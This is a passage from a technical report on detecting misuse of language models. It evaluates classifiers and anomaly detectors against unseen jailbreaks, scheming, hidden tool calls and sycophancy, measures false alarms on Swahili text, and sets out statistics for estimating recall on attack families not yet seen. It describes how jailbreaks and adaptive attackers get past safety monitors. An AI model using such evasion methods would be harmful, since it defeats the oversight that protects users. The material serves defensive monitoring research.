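Another remedy is to train the classifier on more kinds of failure. This may improve recall on an unseen failure only because one of the added failures resembles it. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. This shows that two kinds of deception about tools have something in common, but it doesn't show that training on more kinds of failure helps with new failures in general.

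Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing two ways of using the same data. For each test set, they trained six classifiers, each on the basic training set plus a different one of the other six failures. The "union" catches a conversation if any of the six classifiers flags it. They also trained a single "all-but-one" classifier on the basic set plus all six failures.

The union is a good control because it also benefits when one added failure resembles the test set. Only the all-but-one classifier can learn from several failures at once. If that classifier catches many more conversations than the union, resemblance to a single added failure can't explain the difference.

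| Test set | Original classifier | Union | All-but-one | All-but-one minus union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | −7.4 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | +2.3 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | +17.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | +1.5 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | +23.2 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | −0.6 |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | −2.2 |

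Varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. On the other five sets, the all-but-one classifier did about as well as the union or worse. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to variety, because each of the six classifiers in the union has its own 1% false-positive rate. If they raise false alarms on different conversations, the union's rate could reach 6%, while the all-but-one classifier's stays at 1%. At equal rates, variety would probably look better, and the deficit on jailbreaks might shrink or disappear.

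The control also tests something narrower than what a team needs to know. A team wants to catch new failures, whether the improvement comes from variety or from a lucky resemblance. Across the seven unseen sets, the all-but-one classifiers caught an average of 51.8%, and the original classifier with both detectors caught 39.2%. But the detectors did better on jailbreaks and needed no additional labelled conversations, while the all-but-one classifiers needed at least 8,000.

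### Three remedies for unseen jailbreaks

The researchers repeated the experiments on six language models, so all three remedies can be compared directly on the jailbreak results. The classifier in the last column was trained on the six other failures but on no additional jailbreaks.

| Language model | Classifier alone | With both detectors | With more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
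| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 35.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 58.0% | 63.3% |

Both detectors and varied training raised recall substantially on every model except Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model poorly, because they used the same training settings for all sizes. The large gain from varied training is surprising, since none of the added failures was a jailbreak. On Gemma 2 9B, adding insecure code alone raised jailbreak recall from 46.3% to 59.9%. The researchers report the two remedies only separately, so a team using both would have to measure how much their benefits overlap.

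Larger models also helped, but less reliably. The paper claims that a small classifier with anomaly detectors can match one 20 times larger. Qwen2.5 1.5B with both detectors roughly matched the 32B classifier alone, with an average recall of 36.7% compared to 36.0%. But Gemma 2B with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the 27B classifier alone.

Even in the Qwen comparison, the detectors account for only part of the small model's success. On scheming, the 1.5B classifier beat the 32B one by 35.8% to 24.8% before the researchers added any detector. The result is still useful for a team with little computing power. The Mahalanobis detector adds almost no computation because it uses activations the classifier has already computed, but the perplexity detector requires running a second language model.

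### Flagging harmless conversations in Swahili

All these recall figures assume a 1% false-positive rate on familiar conversations in English. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues took 500 safe conversations from their test data and translated them into Swahili by machine. Only the language was new. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the published average recall:

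| Monitor | Average recall | Jailbreak recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With the uncertainty rating | 41.2% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both detectors | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 2.7% of the lies about missing tools. It evidently scored a change of language as far more unusual than a change from honesty to deception. Perplexity offers a better trade-off here, since it provided more than half of the total gain on jailbreaks while flagging about a ninth as many Swahili conversations.

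The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This is a large improvement for little work, but a Swahili speaker would still be more than seven times as likely to trigger a false alarm as someone writing familiar English. The false alarm rate may also be higher in real use, because the test conversations were machine translations of one kind of data. Real users may mix Swahili with English, use slang or write about subjects that are rare in the reference data.

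#### A small group can use up the false-alarm budget

Suppose a monitor is run on a million harmless conversations, of which 0.5% are in Swahili. At the rates above, it would flag 4,920 of the 5,000 Swahili conversations and 9,950 of the other 995,000, so the Swahili conversations would account for about a third of the false alarms.

Setting the threshold on real traffic would limit the total to 10,000, but it wouldn't make the monitor fair. If the Swahili conversations still had the highest scores, they would make up almost half of that total. The team would have to raise the threshold for everyone else, which would lower recall on attacks in English. Adding Swahili examples to the reference data would therefore help both groups.

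Swahili has 71 to 106 million speakers, according to *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). A detector could treat many smaller languages in the same way, along with legitimate text in unusual forms, such as old legal documents or machine logs. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were harder to predict on average than those by native writers, so a perplexity detector might flag them more often too. Earlier research on English essays had found the opposite, so a team can't assume that the same group is at risk in every language.

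#### Few false alarms can hide missed attacks

The classifier's 0.0% false-positive rate in Swahili has two possible explanations. The classifier may correctly identify the conversations as harmless, or it may give low scores to anything in Swahili. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so testing on it can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether the repaired detector would catch Swahili jailbreaks. Harmless Swahili examples could make those jailbreaks look less anomalous too, and the recall of 44.8% covers only the original failures.

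Azime and colleagues tested safety classifiers for both kinds of error, using harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard, which are widely used, tended to miss harmful prompts, while other specialised classifiers more often flagged harmless ones. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes both problems on social media, where automated systems remove acceptable posts in African languages and leave up hate speech in Swahili.

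Stable results across languages can mislead for a related reason. Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, fitted only to safe English text, had an AUC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But they took the safe prompts for these tests from their own safe corpus instead of using harmless prompts in each language. A detector that flagged everything in French would have done well on the French test. A fair test would compare harmful and harmless prompts in French, as *AfriGuard* does for its languages.

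Higher false-alarm rates in African languages are avoidable. When Azime and colleagues used language models to judge other models' answers, Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment for 3.4% of harmless prompts in English and 10.8% of those in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol returned one for all 823 harmless prompts in both. The researchers also trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on African data, and it performed competitively with much larger models.

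A team may not need training data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a classifier on 13 of them, so that training on each one also helps with similar languages. It is unclear whether a few languages would also be enough for an anomaly detector's reference set, because the detector has to recognise the text as familiar as well as classify its content.

Collecting twenty examples takes little effort once a team knows which group is missing. Someone still has to notice the false alarms, and a person or model that understands the language has to confirm that the conversations are harmless. If the team blocks flagged conversations in the meantime, the people it wrongly turns away may leave, and their conversations will never reach the reference data.

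## Estimating performance on attacks not yet invented

The jailbreaks in MOOD were new to the classifier that Feng and colleagues trained, but people had already invented them. The same is true of every held-out attack family. To estimate a monitor's performance on attacks nobody has invented yet, a team has to assume something about how future attacks will relate to past ones.

Suppose a team holds out each of its eight attack families in turn, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and gets these recalls:

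0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.64, 0.43, 0.11

### What the average estimates

The mean, 0.68, estimates the average recall on new families, provided that they resemble draws from the same pool as the eight known ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) discuss it for medical studies in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. Study results are exchangeable if they may differ but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. For the monitor, exchangeability means the team has no reason to expect a ninth family to be easier or harder to detect than the first eight.

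The mean gives every family equal weight, so it isn't the share of real attacks that the monitor would catch. It may also be slightly too low for the released monitor, which can train on all eight families instead of seven.

The standard deviation of the eight recalls is 0.287, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of

0.68 ± 2.36 × 0.287 / √8 = 0.68 ± 0.24

or 0.44 to 0.92. (The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only eight recalls.) This interval is for the average of the whole pool. A single new family could be far from that average, so its interval has to include the spread between families as well:

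0.68 ± 2.36 × 0.287 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.68 ± 0.72

The interval runs from −0.04 to 1.40, which covers every possible recall from 0 to 1. The eight results therefore give some information about average recall across many new families, but almost none about recall on the next one.

Higgins and colleagues show that a mean can easily hide this difference. They compared eight medical trials that had consistent results with a constructed set of 80 studies whose results conflicted widely. The two sets had the same mean and standard error, but a prediction of the next study's result would be much less certain with the second set.

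An interval that extends below 0 and above 1 also shows that the normal distribution fits recall badly. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) addresses a similar problem with the AUC of medical prediction models at different sites. It recommends converting each value r to log(r / (1 − r)), calculating the interval, and then converting its limits back. For the eight recalls, this gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.99 for a new family. The limits are now possible values, but the interval is hardly more informative.

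Even such a wide interval may be less reliable than it looks. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated intervals that were supposed to contain a new study's true result 95% of the time. When the intervals were based on seven studies with substantially different results, most methods produced intervals that contained the true result only about 80% to 90% of the time on average.

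### The chance of a new worst case

The team can get a more useful result without assuming a normal distribution. If a ninth family is exchangeable with the first eight, its recall is equally likely to hold any of the nine places when all nine are ranked. It therefore has a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11%, of falling below the lowest existing recall, 0.11, and a 2 in 9 chance of falling below the second lowest, 0.43.

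With K known families, the chance that the next one does worse than the worst so far is

1 / (K + 1)

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) uses this kind of argument to build prediction intervals for new groups, such as new patients in a medical database. A 95% interval with upper and lower limits needs at least 39 groups. A lower limit alone needs 19 families, because the next family then has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest recall yet. With eight families, a team can be 89% confident only that recall on the next one will be at least 0.11.

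The 1 in 9 figure is approximate because each known family was tested against a monitor trained on seven families, while the ninth would be tested against one trained on eight. It is also an average over many teams in the same position, some of which will have collected unusually easy families. If 31% of the families in the pool were harder to detect than any the team had seen, the team would have had about a 5% chance of drawing all eight of its families from the other 69% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The team therefore can't confidently rule out that almost a third of new families would be harder to detect than any it has seen.

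More than one new attack family will probably appear while the monitor is in use. If there are K known families and m new ones appear, the chance that the monitor does worse on at least one new family than on any known family is m / (K + m). With eight known families and eight new ones, the chance is 50%.

### Why thousands of prompts per family do not help

A team with 1,000 prompts from each of eight attack families might treat all 8,000 results as independent and report a recall of 0.68 with a margin of error of 0.01. That margin would be about right for more prompts from the same families, but far too small for new families, because the monitor tends to catch or miss the prompts within a family together.

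*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. If a model always gets all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, each passage counts as only one observation. For attack families, the variance of the mean is approximately

(τ² + σ²/n) / K

Here τ² is the variance of true recall between families, σ² is the average variance between prompts in the same family, n is the number of prompts per family and K is the number of families. More prompts reduce only the σ²/n part. In the example, τ² is about 0.081 and σ² about 0.146, so with 100 prompts per family σ²/n is only about 0.0015. Increasing n to 10,000 would shrink the margin of error from 0.240 to 0.238. Doubling the number of families to 16, with the same spread, would shrink it to about 0.15.

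The number of families also determines how far the team can trust the standard formulas for error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars tend to be much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. This team has only eight data points for predicting performance on new families, one for each family it has collected.

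Extra prompts still help measure recall on each known family. They also help once a new family has appeared, since even a few examples of it are more informative about that family than examples from the other eight. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the methods of Dunn and colleagues to this case, in which a forecaster already has some observations from the new group.

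### How often the next attack is from a new family

To estimate the overall miss rate, the team also needs to know how often attackers use new families. It can estimate this from the families that appear only once in its records, using a method called Good–Turing estimation. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

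Suppose the team has recorded 400 attacks in real traffic, and 12 families appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next recorded attack comes from an unseen family is

f₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of families seen once and n is the number of recorded attacks. To see why this works, imagine removing one attack from the records and asking whether its family appears among the other 399. For 12 of the 400 attacks, it doesn't. If the next attack resembles the previous ones, it should also have about a 3% chance of being new.

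The count of 12 is small enough for chance to matter. If it varies as counts of rare, independent events usually do, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5%. A guarantee that assumes nothing about how common each family is would be much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews one such guarantee, and for a sample of 400, one term of its margin of error is about 10 percentage points by itself.

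Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this reasoning to machine learning systems in general. They split a system's accuracy into two parts, one for situations that are well represented in its data and one for the rest, and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose that the monitor misses 5% of attacks from known families. From the held-out tests, the team expects it to miss 32% of attacks from new ones (1 − 0.68). The overall miss rate is then

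0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 32% ≈ 5.8%

The result depends on how finely the team divides attacks into families. Pal and colleagues tested their method on data from motion sensors, where the situations were activities such as walking. When they also distinguished the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement, the number of situations rose from 14 to 78, and a larger share of them had too little data. Similarly, a team that treats every persona as a separate family will find many more families that appear only once. But those "new" families will be easier to detect, because they resemble families in the training data. The team should use the same grouping for the Good–Turing estimate and the held-out tests, so that the 3% and the 32% are based on the same definition of a family.

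#### Repeated attacks

Good–Turing estimation also assumes that attacks arrive independently, but attackers often repeat themselves. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) shows that the method can fail badly when observations come in blocks. Suppose every attacker invents a new attack family and uses it five times before moving on. One attack in five is from a new family. But after 400 attacks, all 80 families appear five times and none appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the share of attacks from new families is zero.

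The team can reduce this problem by counting campaigns instead of individual attacks, where a campaign is all the attempts by one person or group using the same technique. In this example, each of the 80 campaigns would be from a family seen only once, so the team would correctly estimate that the next campaign will also be from a new family.

#### Attacks that nobody counts

The most serious problem is that the 400 recorded attacks are only the ones somebody noticed. If the monitor is the team's main way of noticing attacks, a new family that it misses never enters the records.

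Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it affects estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the case closest to a misuse monitor, in which doctors check only the patients who test positive. They then find too few of the cases that the test missed and overestimate its recall.

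The size of the error depends on how well the monitor detects new families, which is what the team is trying to find out. Suppose the team finds attacks only through the monitor, which catches 95% of attacks from known families. Suppose also that of every 100 recorded attacks, 97 are from known families and three are from new ones. The 97 represent about 102 actual attacks (97 / 0.95). If the monitor catches a fraction r of attacks from new families, the other three represent 3 / r actual attacks.

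| Recall on new families | Actual share of attacks from new families | Actual overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4% | 6% |
| 43% | 6% | 8% |
| 11% | 21% | 23% |
| 1% | 75% | 75% |

All four rows would produce the same records, in which 3% of attacks come from new families. The 5.8% estimate is close to the truth only in the first row, where the monitor detects new families fairly well. If recall on new families is zero, the records contain no information about how common they are.

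Statistical corrections for missing cases often assume that every case is equally likely to be missed. For example, *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) models undetected fraud with a single miss rate for all fraudulent cases. That assumption would be wrong here, because the monitor is more likely to miss unfamiliar attacks.

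A team can better estimate a monitor's recall by finding attacks in ways that don't depend on the monitor. Suppose outside researchers and victims report 60 attacks, and the monitor had flagged 45 of them. This suggests its recall is about 75%, as long as people are as likely to report the attacks it misses as the ones it catches. The team could also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this takes a lot of work. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, reviewing 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably reveal at most one missed attack.

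### Testing in order of time

A team can also estimate performance on future attacks by training on older attacks and testing on newer ones. This method is well established in malware research. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that published results overstated how well Android malware detectors worked because researchers had mixed old and new apps in training. They supported this with tests on 129,000 apps spanning three years.

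An extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) covers 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so random splits hide the effect of new families, as they do with jailbreaks.

The researchers set three conditions for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Harmful and harmless examples must come from the same period.
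- The share of harmful examples in the test must be realistic.

The second condition prevents a shortcut. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can learn to recognise old apps by the Android features they use, instead of recognising malware. A misuse monitor could learn a similar shortcut from jailbreaks written in 2023 and harmless prompts from 2026, since the harmless prompts would mention newer products and events.

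Kan and colleagues tested two detectors, Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. In ordinary cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When all the training data predated the test data, Drebin's score fell to 0.47 and DeepDrebin's to 0.36.

To show how performance changes with time, the researchers also scored each month separately and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT:

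AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁) / 2

Pₖ is the score in month k, and N is the number of months. If a monitor's recall over four months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55, and the AUT is 0.68. These are the yearly results for detectors trained only on apps from 2014:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
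| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the first two years, precision stayed stable while recall fell, so the detectors mainly missed more malware rather than raising more false alarms. Attacks on language models may change faster or slower than Android malware, so these figures don't predict how quickly misuse monitors will become outdated. But a team can use the same method to measure how quickly its own monitor would have become outdated.

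The hardest part is dating the attacks. A team that trains on attacks from before July 2026 should test on techniques that first appeared after that, which excludes a 2023 jailbreak copied in December. The team can put such copies in a separate test of the whole mix of attacks. The same cutoff should apply to the training data of any language model that the monitor uses.

Time-ordered testing improves on holding out attack families at random because it preserves the order in which attackers reacted to earlier defences. However, it covers only one period. If three new families appeared in that period, the team has only three observations of how the monitor handles new families, no matter how many prompts each family contains. The test also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

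### Testing on newly written prompts

A team can have people write new attacks instead of waiting for them to appear. A monitor can't have trained on prompts that didn't exist yet, but it may have trained on prompts from public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used this approach to test ten publicly available monitors from November 2025 or earlier, with 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or a company's security test.

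Qwen3Guard-8B, a monitor from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Eight other monitors in the published comparison also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points.

Some of these falls can be explained by the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. Accuracy counts harmless prompts that a monitor correctly allows, and about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A monitor that allowed everything would therefore have had an accuracy of about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns below give estimates of recall based on the published figures, assuming each monitor had the same false-positive rate on both sets.

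| Monitor | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
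| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, as its recall dropped by about 61 points on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but only about three points of recall. Nearly all of its accuracy drop came from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

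The size of the fall is a poor basis for choosing a monitor, though Young concludes that it should be the main measure and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising. That monitor caught only about half the attacks in either set and wrongly flagged 34% of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a much larger fall, but caught almost as many new attacks and flagged only 12% of harmless prompts.

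The smaller Granite monitor also answered the request instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. In one case, a monitor was asked to judge a request for an example of fake news and wrote the article instead. A team that uses a language model as a monitor should check for this failure separately, because the output may contain no usable verdict.

#### Why the scores fell

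The study gives error rates for each type of prompt, averaged over the monitors:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New: business framing | 28 | 96.8% |
| New: borderline cases | 10 | 88.9% |
| New: several steps | 10 | 84.4% |
| New: social pressure | 10 | 84.4% |
| New: research framing | 47 | 76.6% |
| Public: jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 56.9% |
| Public: classified jailbreak techniques | 299 | 54.8% |
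| Public: JailbreakBench | 100 | 8.9% to 27.8% |

One possible explanation is that the monitors had trained on the public prompts (contamination). Young considers this likely but notes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also used different techniques and may have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed.

Some of the errors may also be disagreements about what counts as misuse. The published examples of new prompts include a customer's request for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A monitor that allows these prompts hasn't necessarily missed an attack. The study's two annotators agreed closely on such labels, but they may both have applied a stricter rule than the monitor's developers intended.

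The stated margin of error for the new set, 8.2 points, was calculated as if the 145 prompts were independent. More than half of them use a business or research framing, so the margin is much larger when estimating performance on other new techniques.

Stable accuracy under changed instructions also did not predict success on the new prompts, although the paper suggests that it could indicate how well a monitor generalises. When Young changed the instructions given to five of the monitors, Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point, the least of the five, but it had the largest fall on the new prompts.

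A team can separate some of the possible explanations for a drop in recall on new attacks by commissioning two sets of new prompts. One set uses techniques from the training data in fresh wording, and the other uses techniques absent from that data. If recall falls on the first set, the monitor has probably memorised prompts or their style. If it falls only on the second, the more likely cause is that the techniques are new to the monitor, although they may also be harder to detect. The prompt writers should not see the training data, and each set should include harmless prompts with the same framing, such as a real question from a security team.

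### Attackers choose what works

All of these estimates are too optimistic if attackers respond to the monitor. Suppose that the eight families in the first example are equally common when the team releases its monitor, so the monitor catches 68% of attacks. Attackers then drop the techniques that fail. If each family's share of later attacks is proportional to the fraction of its attacks that got through, the family with a recall of 0.11 becomes the most common. Overall recall falls to about 46%, even though nobody has invented a new attack and the monitor hasn't changed.

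New families go through the same selection. An attacker may try twenty ideas in private and use only the one that gets past the monitor. The team can't treat that family as a random draw from the pool, so exchangeability doesn't hold, and the 1 in 9 result would underestimate the chance of a new worst case.

Higgins and colleagues reject the idea that medical studies are a random sample from a population of possible studies, because researchers design each one in response to earlier results. They argue that exchangeability can still be a reasonable judgement about the effects being studied. That judgement is harder to defend for attacks, because the team knows in advance which way the attackers' choices will push the results.

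In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for the majority. More data from old attacks can't correct a performance estimate for this adaptation, because the old attackers were responding to other defences.

Selection matters less for people who copy a jailbreak they found online and give up when it fails, so estimates based on past attacks may be quite accurate for them. The estimates are least reliable for attackers with the time and skill to probe the monitor.

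### What each estimate can support

The estimates can be ranked by how much they require a team to assume about the future, from least to most:

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on each held-out family | Finding weaknesses and comparing monitors | Covers only known families |
| Newly written prompts | Showing that a high score depends on familiar prompts | Depends on the writers' ideas and labels |
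| Time-ordered test | Estimating how quickly the monitor becomes outdated | Covers one period and only attacks that someone noticed |
| The 1 in K + 1 result | A rough minimum for the chance of a new worst case | Attackers can choose families that the monitor misses |
| Mean over held-out families | Expected recall if new families resemble old ones | The same selection, plus a wide interval |
| Overall miss rate using Good–Turing | A rough minimum for planning | Leaves out undetected attacks |

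Comparing two monitors is easier than predicting how either will perform, because both are tested on the same attack families. Suppose a second monitor has recalls of 0.98, 0.94, 0.93, 0.86, 0.75, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.14 on the eight families. Its mean is 0.725, well inside the first monitor's interval of 0.44 to 0.92. But the second monitor does better than the first on every family, by 2 to 7 points. The average improvement is 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 6. The team has good evidence that the second monitor is better on families like these, even though it can't predict either monitor's recall on the next family.

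The team can reasonably report that recall ranged from 11% to 96% when each of eight attack families was held out in turn. This is a test result, and readers can see from the low end that a new technique might get past the monitor almost every time. Saying that the monitor catches 68% of new attacks would be a forecast that depends on attackers not adapting.

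## Deciding what the released monitor trains on, and updating it

After its held-out tests, a team still has to decide whether the monitor it releases should train on the attacks it held out.

### Four release policies

The simplest policy is to run the held-out tests, then train a final monitor on every known attack family and release it. But the released monitor then differs from the ones the team tested, and no unfamiliar family remains to test it on. More training data usually helps, so the final monitor will probably handle new families at least as well as the tested ones did, though adding one family can lower recall on others. The team can still check the final monitor's false-positive rate and its recall on fresh examples of known families. If both are close to those of the test monitors, the held-out results are more likely to apply to the final monitor.

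A team can instead seal one attack family, permanently keeping it out of training and tuning. It can then test the exact monitor it releases on an unfamiliar technique, and compare successive versions on the same attacks. However, one family gives only one observation of how the monitor handles new techniques, and repeated use makes the test less reliable. If the team rejects three candidates because they did badly on the sealed family and releases the fourth, it has tuned on that family. Real attackers will use the sealed technique too, so a team that trains on its own live traffic has to find those attacks and remove them.

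Rotation holds out a different attack family for each release, so no family stays out of training for long. But the results are hard to compare across releases. If recall is 80% on role-play in one release and 8% on prompt injection in the next, the drop may only mean that prompt injection is harder to detect. Each version also has to start from weights that never trained on the held-out family, or it will keep some of what it learned about that family. And a jailbreak that one release blocks may work again on the next if its family is then held out.

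The last policy is to let an outside tester hold attacks that the developer never sees. This is the best protection against tuning on the test, and it applies to the released monitor itself. *BELLS-O* and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* are both outside evaluations, and the second found that specialised monitors all performed relatively poorly. However, the developer can't fix weaknesses it doesn't know about. A tester who finds a serious jailbreak therefore needs to disclose it, even though it can no longer serve as a hidden test, and write a replacement. The developer can also learn about the hidden attacks by submitting many versions and comparing their scores, so the tester should limit the number of submissions.

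Anthropic runs a bug bounty in which security researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for the company to review. The submissions give the company new attacks to train on rather than a hidden test.

### What a sealed family costs

Suppose that the sealed family makes up 2% of attacks. The monitor catches 60% of them, and would catch 95% if it had trained on the family. The extra share of all attacks that it misses is

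0.02 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.007, or 0.7%

In a year with 10,000 attacks, 200 come from the sealed family, and the monitor misses 80 of them instead of 10. If recall on all other attacks is 95%, total misses rise from 500 to 570. Rotating the held-out family among ten equally common ones would add more misses, because 10% of attacks would come from the held-out family at any time. If recall on that family were again 60% instead of 95%, the monitor would miss a further 3.5% of all attacks.

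The extra misses can increase after release, because attackers who notice that the sealed technique works will use it more. If its share of attacks reaches 20%, the extra misses reach 7%.

Whether 0.7% is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed attacks can do. If each of the 70 produces a spam campaign that does $100 of damage, sealing the family costs $7,000 a year, which may be a fair price for a good test. But if one missed attack in 1,000 leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, the expected cost of the 70 misses is $70 million, which is more than any test result is worth. A team should therefore not seal a family from a released monitor that guards against harms such as biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. Nor can the team seal the technique only for milder topics, because a monitor that trains on weapons requests disguised by a technique has already seen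 that technique when it appears in a request for spam.

The team can also train two monitors in the same way, one on every family and one without the sealed family, then release the first and test the second. Users get a monitor trained on every known family, and the only extra work is a second training run. But the sealed-family result then describes the test copy rather than the released monitor, which is also the main weakness of retraining on everything. The team can check how similar the two monitors are by comparing them on the other families and on harmless traffic.

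For most teams, the best combination is probably a released monitor trained on everything, test copies for measurement, and an outside tester for the most severe harms.

### Retraining every week

A monitor trained on every known attack family still becomes outdated. Frequent retraining helps, but someone has to label the new data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor could label its own training data.

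Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real conversations from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers used archived vote counts to simulate what attackers would have tried each day. Half of the simulated choices favoured templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from online forums. The researchers added a unique harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so the monitor couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

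The monitor is a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the first month of labelled data. Each week, it labelled the new prompts as harmful or harmless. The researchers added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, retrained the monitor, and used it on the next week's prompts. These are the miss rates at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Jailbreaks missed |
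|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 13.1% |
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |
| Unsupervised monitor for unseen attacks | 4.1% |

Retraining with correct labels every week also gave a miss rate of 0.2%, so here the monitor's own labels worked as well as human ones. The benefit of retraining was clearer at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the monitor that was never retrained missed 5.5% of jailbreaks in the last month and the self-trained one missed 0.3%.

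These results show that a monitor can keep up with slow change. The 3,000 prompts used only 76 templates, an average of about 40 prompts per template, so most jailbreaks in a given week probably used a template that had already appeared. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the monitor.

### Learning from one's own errors

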